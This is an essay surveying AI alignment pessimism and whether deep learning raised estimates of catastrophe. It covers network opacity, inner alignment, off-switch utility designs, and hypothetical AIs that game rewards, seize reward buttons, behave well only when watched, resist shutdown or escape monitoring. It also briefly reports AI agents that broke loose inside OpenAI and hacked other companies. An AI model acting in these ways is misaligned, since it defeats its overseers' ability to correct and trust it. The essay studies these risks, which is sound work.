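# Why some alignment pessimists say deep learning made catastrophe more likely

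## What alignment pessimists expected before deep learning

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment pessimists think that people will probably fail to align superhuman AI on the present course, with catastrophic results that could include the death of everyone. Their best-known arguments come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares led for years. Some people who already held this view say that the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, made them more pessimistic.

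Pessimists give very high probabilities of AI catastrophe. Kevin Roose, in a New York Times profile that DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who once advised MIRI, puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.9% or more, and Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI, puts it at more than 90%. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reported Soares's view that a child born today is probably more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school, which implies roughly even odds or worse of being killed by AI by the early 2040s.

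Other prominent figures give lower numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe within a century. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction and the survey question had a time limit. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with anything like current methods. A person could fully accept that claim and still put the overall risk well below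 95%, because they expect governments to step in before anyone builds it.

### The older argument

The pessimists' original case did not depend on neural networks. It concerned any agent good enough at reaching its goals, however people built it. Theorists usually describe such a goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

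$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. A more intelligent agent estimates probabilities more accurately and considers more actions. $U$ represents the agent's goal, which in principle can be anything. Yudkowsky, in a list of difficulties on MIRI's website, calls this independence of goals from intelligence "orthogonality." He combines it with "instrumental convergence," the idea that whether $U$ counts paperclips or mathematical proofs, the agent does better if it has more resources and nobody can stop it. Humans are made of resources and might interfere, so most goals, pursued hard enough, are incompatible with human survival. A goal that would let people survive is hard to specify, because human values are complicated and people cannot list them by introspection alone.

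Orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which goals a particular way of building AI would tend to produce. The argument therefore depends largely on its last step, getting a good goal into the machine, and the way the machine is built matters for that step.

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was hopeful about that step. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) described a program called Friendly AI, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved in advance, just by inspecting Deep Blue, that it would win, but an inspection might have revealed that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. This is useful to know because a system with the right aim can try another tactic when one fails. Yudkowsky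 and his colleagues hoped for something similar with advanced AI. Because code runs almost perfectly predictably on a chip, designers might get strong guarantees about what a system was trying to do, even if it rewrote itself a million times.

Keeping the same aims through that kind of rewriting is called reflective stability, and Yudkowsky and colleagues thought most utility functions would have it. They wrote that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want to kill anyone. They thought the hard part was choosing the right mind to begin with. They suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking questions or scanning brains, so a programmer wouldn't have to type in all of human morality. They hoped to verify the agent's motivation, wherever its content came from.

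They hedged all of this. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and they had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, though they did not rule it out. They also gave no probability of catastrophe, writing that it was not their job to predict whether things would go well or badly.

### A rule in a program and a rule in a network

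A programmer can write one line of code, `(a + b) % 113`, to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Anyone who knows the notation can work out from that line what the program will do with every possible input.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that the engineers who designed Deep Blue by hand could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant.

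In deep learning, people use a search to find rules instead of writing them. Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, starts with the simplest case, a straight line $y = ax + b$, where the search is for the values of $a$ and $b$ that best fit the data. A neural network is a much bigger formula with many more adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some of the weights, adds up the products and (in a common version) replaces any negative sum with zero before passing the results on.

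Engineers find good weights by gradient descent. They start with random values and measure the network's error $L$ on some examples. For every weight $w$ they calculate how the error would change if that weight went up a little, then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The people training the network repeat this step until the network performs well. Nobody needs to know how to do the task.

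Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this with the 113-hour clock. They trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those sums right and did badly on the rest, which is what memorizing looks like. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it started getting nearly all the others right, so it must have learned some general rule. But the network contained more than 200,000 weights, going by the dimensions in the paper, and nothing resembling the line of code above.

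The rule turned out to be trigonometry. The network converts each number into a position on a circle (five circles, in fact, each with its own frequency) and combines the two positions into a single rotation. It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

with one value of $k$ for each circle. At the correct answer all five waves peak together; elsewhere they tend to cancel out. Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the calculation. Without the five key frequencies the network did no better than chance, and without all the other frequencies it did slightly *better* than before.

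People can sometimes work out how a trained network functions, but it takes effort, and the work may not carry over to a similar network. Networks that multiply in the same kind of clock arithmetic remained poorly understood until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that earlier researchers had been using mathematics suited to addition. Analyzed with the right mathematics, these networks also turned out to use a simple method, in which logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

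These are toys, and no one worries about their motives. But pessimists and at least some of the people building the large systems agree on the difference these toys illustrate. Amodei approvingly quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built," and accepts that nobody knows precisely why such a system chooses one word over another.

### From the 2000s to 2025

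The pessimist literature took shape while neural networks were still weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about extinction risks in 2002 and about the ethics of superintelligence in 2003. In 2008 Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives," an early statement of the idea that AIs with different goals would compete for the same resources, and Yudkowsky published a long chapter on AI as a global risk. Neural networks already existed, and some pessimists had warned about them. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares date neural networks to 1943 and the first use of gradient descent on networks with more than one layer to 1967. Deep networks remained hard to train for decades afterward, partly because researchers lacked tricks as simple as starting with smaller random numbers.

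In 2012 a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to the method. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. A successor to AlphaGo, AlphaZero, trained only by playing against itself and, as Yudkowsky points out in his list for MIRI, took about a day to surpass human knowledge of Go.

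Large language models came next. Engineers train these networks first to predict text and then to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Yudkowsky had despaired before ChatGPT appeared. He announced a strategy of "death with dignity" in a spring 2022 post that some readers took for an April Fools' joke, and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment.

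Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed events twelve months later, including AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies.

### Likely, or likelier than before?

Pessimists who say that deep learning made matters worse give three reasons:

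- Nobody can read a trained network well enough to tell what it is trying to do, which is what the Friendly AI program had hoped to learn by inspection.
- There is no written goal to check, because engineers choose only what to reward or penalize in training, and the aims that result may be different.
- Progress came sooner and faster than they had expected, which leaves less time for solving anything else.

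Each of these is supposed to be an update, meaning a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, made in response to evidence. Whether deep learning makes catastrophe *more likely than people thought before* is easily confused with whether it makes catastrophe likely. Someone who said 95% in 2005 and says 95% today thinks catastrophe very likely but has not updated. Someone who has gone from 1% to 5% has made a large update and still expects things to turn out fine. Showing that networks are opaque may be enough to justify a high probability, but justifying a higher one than before also requires knowing what the person assumed earlier, perhaps that AI would be readable, or perhaps that it wouldn't.

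Pessimists often say how likely they think catastrophe is without saying whether deep learning made it more likely. Yudkowsky's list for MIRI includes the inscrutable matrices, the lack of any way to put a chosen aim inside a system or verify that it is there, and the prospect of sudden gains in ability. He offers them as reasons to expect disaster, without saying whether he once thought it less likely. A writer in Lawfare observes that AI has changed a great deal since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable. When Roose asked Yudkowsky whether progress in studying the insides of AI models had given him any hope, he compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. His answer suggests that he thinks his theory still holds, but it doesn't show whether he was less worried twenty years ago.

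The published percentages don't help much either. Roose gives no date for the conversation in which he heard the 99.5% figure, and Yudkowsky has since told him to "stop making up these numbers." Moving from 95% to 99.5% also cuts the chance of survival from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. The odds of catastrophe rise from 19 to 1 to 199 to 1, so justifying the move would take evidence about ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A pessimist could therefore make a very large update that hardly changes the percentage, or make none and sound just as alarmed. As a result, the percentages do little to counter the suspicion, voiced by the reviewer Clara Collier among others, that these people would have seen any technology as bad news.

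## The first reason for alarm: nobody can read the trained network

A system is opaque if people can inspect its parts but cannot readily work out why it behaves as it does. The pessimists' argument from opacity starts with how gradient descent chooses weights. The error $L$ depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same answers on the training examples have the same error, however differently they arrive at those answers.

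There are a great many ways to arrive at them. Some of this variety is harmless. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes nothing about what the network does, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, puts the number of equivalent orderings for a layer of just ten at more than 3.5 million. Pessimists worry about networks that agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. The small network that Nanda and colleagues taught to add on a 113-hour clock gives an idea of how many of these there could be. Its training left out about 8,900 sums, and for each of these any of 113 answers would have been consistent with the training data. The number of rules that fit the data perfectly was therefore about

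$$113^{8900},$$

which has more than 18,000 digits. Exactly one of those rules is clock addition. While it was only memorizing, the network followed one of the others.

Nanda and colleagues could see this happening because they knew the answers to the sums they had left out. Developers can run the same kind of check in any situation they can safely set up and grade. But Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" (2022), his list of difficulties for MIRI, that the situations that matter most can't be safely set up. Developers can't let an AI do something lethal and correct it afterward, so they have to train and test it while mistakes are survivable, then rely on its good behavior carrying over to conditions where they aren't. An AI that could overpower its makers would also have an option that no weaker AI had, so tests on weaker AIs can't directly show whether it would take that option.

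An AI may also behave well during a test because it knows it is being watched. MIRI's *The Problem* compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you're looking, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

So an AI that wants roughly what its makers want could get good test results, but so could one that wants something else and behaves well for now. To tell them apart, somebody would have to look at the mechanism. Yudkowsky complains that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices." He writes that researchers can draw graphs of which words a model attends to, but can't tell from them whether it was planning to kill anyone.

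The argument depends on reading and testing both failing for a system powerful enough that its makers don't get a second attempt. Opacity alone isn't frightening, since many image classifiers are unreadable too, and people mostly learn what they need to know about them by trying them on more images.

### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares call the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted." *Resources for Chapter 2*, in the book's online supplement, says that AIs are code running on computers but violate assumptions people usually make about human inventions. One such assumption is that somebody knows why each part is there. When a *60 Minutes* interviewer objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton disagreed, saying that people had designed the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution.

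Engineers understand a lot about a network, including its layout, the arithmetic it performs and the rule that adjusts its weights. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this understanding is at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, and an explanation in terms of quantum fields could be correct but wouldn't help them.

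Few specialists dispute that large networks are opaque. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a briefing, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Researchers have made real progress at reading networks. Yudkowsky and Soares are fans of the work, but guess that the field has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way it needs to go.

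Yudkowsky doesn't think reading the network would be enough, either. If developers learned that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't. If they trained the AI against the detector that had caught it, they would get partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that were harder to detect. MIRI adds that there are no dedicated "badness" circuits to monitor, because the persistence that makes an AI useful would also make it dangerous. An AI's concepts may also be too foreign to translate well into human ones. Philosophers have a related worry about scientific uses of machine learning. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses what Paul Humphreys calls "representational opacity" and attributes part of the problem to the fact that nobody can tell how a network represents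 what it models.

All of this makes the outlook worse, but it weakens the claim that opacity is the reason. If reading a network would have helped less than hoped, then people lost less when AI turned out to be unreadable.

Duncan Sabien, then working at MIRI, made the comparison explicit in 2025. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had argued that alignment was hard even for a machine built from parts "that you thoroughly understand." Sabien wrote that deep learning made this worse, because people now grow the systems and have even less reason to be confident. He stressed that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority, but he recalled Yudkowsky always being fairly agnostic about which technique would produce advanced AI. The reason, as he recalled it, was that any system able to end war or invent a cure for aging would be very hard to make safe, and that it would be far easier to build one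 that didn't care about people than one that did.

This is an unusually clear statement that deep learning is worse than the alternative, though it gives little indication of how much worse. Sabien attributed most of the difficulty to the need to hit a small target, which would also apply to a hand-built machine, and treated opacity as making that target harder to hit.

### Soares's three obstacles

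In a 2023 essay, Soares argued that AI used to be a science. In the decades when AI didn't work very well, researchers tried to develop a theory of how minds work. They failed, and most of their successors no longer try, since the quickest way to a more powerful system is a bigger network and more data. Soares accepts that people understand some things about networks, but says they can't do what one would expect of people who understood them well, such as writing by hand a program that does part of what a trained AI does, or predicting its strange failures before anyone sees them. Unless that changes, he sees three obstacles to any plan for alignment.

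Soares argues that the knowledge needed to aim an AI would also help people make it more powerful. He expects that anyone who got a good look inside a language model would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it enough to aim the system would also remove a lot of waste. He guesses that the big gains in ability would come before the big gains in alignment, so alignment researchers would always be catching up.

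Critics have answered that making a network safe and making it more powerful may require different kinds of knowledge. Developers need a training plan that reliably produces certain broad properties to make a network behave well in new situations, but they would need to know its algorithms in detail to rewrite it as a leaner and more powerful machine. They could conceivably get the first kind of knowledge without the second. Soares's claim also complicates the idea that opacity made catastrophe more likely. If understanding speeds up AI as much as he thinks, a readable technology would have been easier to direct but would also have become dangerous sooner, and it isn't obvious which effect would have been larger.

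Even if governments halted progress and let only the safest projects go ahead, Soares says, officials would still have to work out which projects those were. One company would point out that its AI rarely uses bad words. Another would have test results showing that its AI can't deceive people *yet*, and a third would have set its AIs to report on each other. Soares thinks officials could perhaps cope if several teams had detailed, competing theories and had shown that they could use them to make predictions. He doubts that officials could sort through hunches and promises, particularly if the right answer was to reject every project.

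The last obstacle is that even a good theory can fail the first time people depend on it. Newton's mechanics works well for most purposes, but anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. A theory of AI tested only on weaker systems might fail in a similar way on stronger ones. Some readers of the essay suggested raising the stakes gradually, inside an environment secure enough that the AI couldn't get out. That would help if people could build such an environment, but the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI are a reason to doubt that companies reliably do.

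### What exactly is opaque?

Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input, and *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor might give the first kind of explanation for a diagnosis by pointing at a patch on an x-ray, and the second kind by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

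Søgaard starts from a model that anyone can follow, such as a short chain of if-then rules, and adds one feature of neural networks at a time to find out what causes each kind of opacity. Smoothly varying numbers don't make the model unreadable, and neither do thresholds or intermediate quantities with no everyday name. (Mass is the product of volume and density, and people understand it easily.) But people can no longer follow the chain if it grows to a million rules, so size is enough for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from learning in small steps whose order affects the result, and Søgaard thinks even a network with two weights would have it.

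This distinction is useful because the pessimists' two slogans express different complaints. "Inscrutable matrices" is about inference, and "grown, not crafted" is mostly about training. If Søgaard is right about size, an enormous hand-written program could be just as hard to follow as a network. But its programmers would at least have had a reason for including each piece, and could have written that reason down.

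Training-opacity may be permanent. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the somewhat broader term "learning opacity" for the failure to understand how a network's weights change during training. They compare training to natural systems in which small differences grow, such as a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. The result of training can depend on the random starting weights and on the data, and each adjustment affects the ones that follow. Networks learn through these features and couldn't learn the same way without them, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. According to *The Opacity of Descent*, researchers can't predict what kind of solution training will find, and they come to understand it only afterward.

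The argument from opacity requires that nobody can read a finished network before it becomes dangerous. Researchers could conceivably read one without knowing how training produced it, and Nanda and colleagues did read the clock network after it was trained.

Some philosophers go further than the pessimists. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes the ordinary black box, where analysts don't know what a system does, from "deep opacity," where they cannot possibly know what it might do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes language models as opaque in principle as well as in practice. Yudkowsky explicitly denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The supplement to *If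 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives "Probably" as its short answer to whether people could ever understand intelligence. The pessimists claim that people won't understand it in time. This is easier to defend than a claim of impossibility, but it depends on how fast research goes.

Søgaard also argues that networks are less opaque than people. He imagines a doctor whose sleep apnea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She now relies partly on eyebrows to diagnose the condition, without realizing it. No one can print out her neurons, but people can inspect every calculation a network makes. Still, people have long experience of how others behave when they gain power or think nobody is looking, and they didn't need to read brains to get it. If an AI's thinking is as alien as Yudkowsky believes, that experience won't carry over.

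### Does training favor simple rules?

Even if many mechanisms could pass the tests, it doesn't follow that the network might contain anything at all. The number of possible rules for the clock network had 18,000 digits, and the network still learned addition.

One critic of the book, who shares its fear of superintelligence, pressed this point in an online exchange with Sabien and another MIRI employee. Sabien had compared an AI to a complicated shape that fits the training data, and said that countless other shapes would fit about equally well. The critic objected that training doesn't choose among them at random. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones, because they need fewer weights or still work when some weights are a little off. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to run into them.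 In an idealized version, the chance of ending up with a function $f$ that fits the data is

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$. Each extra bit halves the chance. Listing arbitrary answers to the clock network's 8,900 unseen sums would take about 60,000 bits, while the rule for addition fits on one line.

Real networks follow this formula only loosely, but there is evidence that training is more regular than the book suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if people trained it twice. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that they could move gradually from the weights of one training run to those of another without the error rising much. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained networks can have internal representations similar enough for one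 network to use another's. These findings are compatible with the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe, since two runs can end with different weights and nearly the same behavior. Companies also steer language models with human ratings and written principles, which would be puzzling if the outcome of training were unpredictable.

Sabien replied that the preference for simplicity is real and a reason for slightly more hope, but too weak to solve the problem. His colleague answered that the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one the developers intended, because data contain regularities that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019, for instance, that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to a human viewer. Sabien's colleague could see why training would make an AI efficient, but didn't see why it would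 also make it nice.

An AI that learns from human ratings could learn to give true and helpful answers, or to give answers that the raters will like. Both rules are simple, and they give the same answers wherever the raters judge correctly. Where the raters go wrong, the second rule fits the data better. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly argues that people's mistakes are regular and easy to describe, so the best predictor of their ratings will include them. A preference for simple rules doesn't prevent the AI from learning the second rule, and may encourage it.

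So the objection counts against the idea that an unread network could end up with almost any goal, but it doesn't show that the goal will be the right one. The critic mostly accepted this and agreed that developers might choose the wrong data and that everyone might die as a result. But the critic insisted that choosing the wrong data is a different problem from having no idea what training will produce, and that it calls for different precautions. If behavior follows predictably from data, people can learn a good deal about an AI by studying its training data, even if they can't read its weights. That is some comfort when a model is trained mainly on human writing, but the critic expects the comfort to fade once AIs train other AIs on AI-written material faster than anyone can check it.

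## The second reason for alarm: there is no written goal to check

An engineer who builds an agent around a utility function has to write the function down, and other people can then read it. Soares illustrated this in a 2017 talk with the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. As a computer program, the broom would try to pick the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$. The utility function $U$ would stay as Mickey wrote it, however intelligent the broom became.

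Suppose he writes that $U$ is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Anyone who reads that definition can find two faults in it before the broom moves. First, a full cauldron scores 1 whether or not the workshop is flooded, so the broom has no reason to avoid a flood. Second, the broom has no reason to stop pouring. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it 99.99% sure, then pouring raises its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, and nothing in $U$ counts against it. In the film the workshop floods, which Soares thought was "pretty realistic."

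The designers would also want to know whether $U$ would survive if the agent rewrote itself. An agent that is considering a new utility function $U'$ has to judge the change by the one it has now, so it will keep $U$ if

$$\sum_o P(o \mid \text{keep } U)\,U(o) \;>\; \sum_o P(o \mid \text{adopt } U')\,U(o).$$

This is Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill, and the reason MIRI expected reflective stability from most utility functions.

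But an agent that wants to keep its goal may not be able to. It would have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it couldn't predict one by one. If it demanded proof that the successor's reasoning was sound, it would run into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that trusts only proofs therefore can't fully trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

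### Designing an agent that people could check

MIRI called its work on such problems "highly reliable agent design." In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, compared this work to writing autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about what an autopilot won't do choose a different architecture than they would if they were trying to save design effort. He thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms," and MIRI didn't want to build that kind of system.

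Researchers in this program studied how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, make decisions, and handle mathematical questions it hasn't had time to work out. They also studied how an agent could trust a smarter successor. They hoped to understand these things well enough that a designer could say why an agent would behave well, instead of running it to find out whether it did.

Their work on off switches is a good example of what a written goal makes possible. An agent that wants to fill cauldrons has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fill anything while it's off. Suppose its designers give it a normal utility function $U_N$ and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down, with a button to switch between them. Now the agent has a reason to press the button itself, or to guard it, depending on which function is easier to satisfy. One proposed fix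 was to compensate the agent exactly:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + c & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is whatever amount makes the expected utility of the two cases equal. The agent then gains nothing by interfering with the button. Unfortunately, it also behaves as if the chance of anyone pressing the button were zero. It would let an upgrade delete the code connected to the button, or build helper programs that ignored it.

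Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors could see this flaw on paper, without putting anyone at risk. But they hadn't found a fix, and in 2017 Soares said the state of the art wasn't much more advanced. So a written goal would have been easier to debug, but specialists who had one couldn't get it right even for a single button.

### What training provides instead

Engineers who train a neural network write down the error $L$, also called the loss function, but they don't write any aims the network ends up with. Those are somewhere in the weights. After training, engineers can delete $L$, and the network will run exactly as before. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea that a loss function is basically a wish in English that comes true with enough computing power.

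Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten squares. Its makers give it 10 points for touching a coin and take off 1 point for every step. In training, the coin is always on square 10, next to the right-hand wall, and only the starting square changes. Starting from square 4, a robot that aims for the coin and one that aims for the wall both take six steps to the right and score 4 points. They will get equal scores on every training level, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

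Then somebody puts the coin on square 2. The first robot takes two steps left and scores 8. The second walks six steps to the wall, away from the coin, and scores −6. Researchers have produced this kind of failure in a real agent trained on a video game. If the makers had written `aim = wall` in a program, a colleague would have spotted the mistake immediately.

Stephen McAleese, who discusses a similar example, points out that more varied training data would help. If one training level in a hundred started the robot on square 4 and put the coin on square 2, the wall robot would score 14 points less in that level, or 0.14 points less on average, and training would start to weed it out. This is a good answer to the wall problem, but it doesn't work against a robot whose goal is a high score, because that robot will go for the coin wherever the makers put it, at least until it finds a way to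 change the scoreboard. No arrangement of coins can expose it, since the makers judge robots only by their score. Yudkowsky has made a similar point about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. By experimenting, it might discover that it could also get its reward by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues gave this problem its usual name, *inner alignment*, in the paper Risks from Learned Optimization. They considered networks that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search for whatever does best by some internal standard. Inner alignment is the problem of making that standard match the training objective, while *outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Risks from Learned Optimization did not settle when training would produce an internal optimizer at all.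 Soares had already warned in his 2017 talk that applying gradient descent to a black box would by default produce a goal that matched the intended one in training but diverged from it later. He thought the most important part of alignment was designing systems so that people could "crack open the hood" and compare the two goals.

Pessimists often use human evolution as their example. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares notes that natural selection favored genes that spread, yet people didn't end up wanting whatever food would best spread their genes. They acquired complicated tastes instead, such as preferring ice cream frozen to melted. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution chose genes, and brains then learned what to like from experience during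 life. People like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, which roughly fits a developer's expectation that a system will come to want what it is rewarded for. Pope is right that evolution tells us little about gradient descent, which adjusts the network itself. But the robot in the corridor got rewards only for touching coins, and it could still have ended up wanting the wall.

### The two-layer argument

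In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he thought people would craft AIs by hand. A defender of the book replied on the forum LessWrong that the argument used to have one layer and now has two.

The original layer was mainly about reflective stability. It also included a subtler worry that an agent searching for good explanations of its data might settle on ones that systematically misled it, and in extreme cases stumble on a process with aims of its own. The defender thought people could have solved these problems with enough understanding and careful design, which MIRI was attempting. Deep learning added the problem of inner alignment. On this view, a process with its own aims used to be an accident that a good designer would prevent, but companies are now creating one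 on purpose by training systems to pursue goals. The defender considers the inner alignment problem "almost unavoidable" when people grow an AI instead of engineering it.

Reflective stability is also still a problem, and it may be a worse one. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, discusses AIs that have no fixed goal and pursue different things in different situations. He expects them to make their goals more consistent. Someone who passed up free money every Tuesday, because they didn't care about money on Tuesdays, would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. Competent research requires some long-term goals, so an AI that could do it would have a reason to merge or drop any aims that got in the way. None of this requires a sudden explosion of intelligence. Gillen admits that he doesn't know how strong this pressure would be, and a commenter replied that a mind could in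 principle be very capable, want to help, and deliberately avoid pushing too hard. But if Gillen is right, developers can't rely on the inequality that protected $U$, because there may be no single $U$ for it to protect, and their tests would measure the aims the AI had before it changed them.

The two-layer argument gives a reason for an *update*, which much pessimist writing lacks. Let $s$ be the chance that people manage to specify a good goal, and $k$ the chance that the goal then survives as the AI improves itself. A hand-built AI turns out well with probability

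$$s \times k.$$

For a trained AI there is another factor, the chance $t$ that training actually gives it the goal people specified:

$$s \times t \times k.$$

If $t$ is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, someone who gave the hand-built AI a 20% chance of turning out well should give the trained one 2%, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 98%. These numbers are illustrations, and the defender of the book gave none. But any $t$ below 1 makes the outlook worse, *provided that the other numbers stay the same*.

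### Could anyone have written the goal?

The main objection is that the pessimists' argument has changed. They used to stress how hard it would be to write a good utility function. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, far away from it. The device could do that by throwing her out. A wish that captured everything the person wanted would have to mention her survival, her health, and many other things people never think to say. If writing all this into a utility function was nearly impossible, then losing the chance to write one made little difference.

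Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have since made this part much easier. He acknowledges that MIRI never thought an advanced AI would fail to *understand* human values. His claim is about whether people would have a function they could use to judge how good a described outcome is. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered moral questions about as well as an ordinary person and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

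Barnett has some evidence that MIRI expected this to be harder. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was communication, because no set of training examples could fully convey a category like "good." MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, treated learning human values as a separate research problem, on top of designing reliable agents. In 2010, Yudkowsky also praised another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If he believed that, he can't have expected AIs to be good at English years before they were dangerous. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI employee, later conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AIs would be so good at language so early.

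Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he has never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to *want* the right thing. The complexity of human values mattered because an AI is very unlikely to end up wanting what people want by luck if that takes a lot of information to describe. His earlier writing supports this account. In 2004 he wrote that saying what we want from a friendly AI "isn't the hardest part of the problem," and compared it to explaining toast as opposed to explaining a toaster oven.

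A 2016 paper by Soares on value learning contains evidence for both sides. Barnett quotes its statement that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." Soares replied by quoting the abstract, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. MIRI evidently thought that learning what people want and getting a machine to act on it were both hard, and that the second was harder. Barnett is therefore right that good news about the first should count for something.

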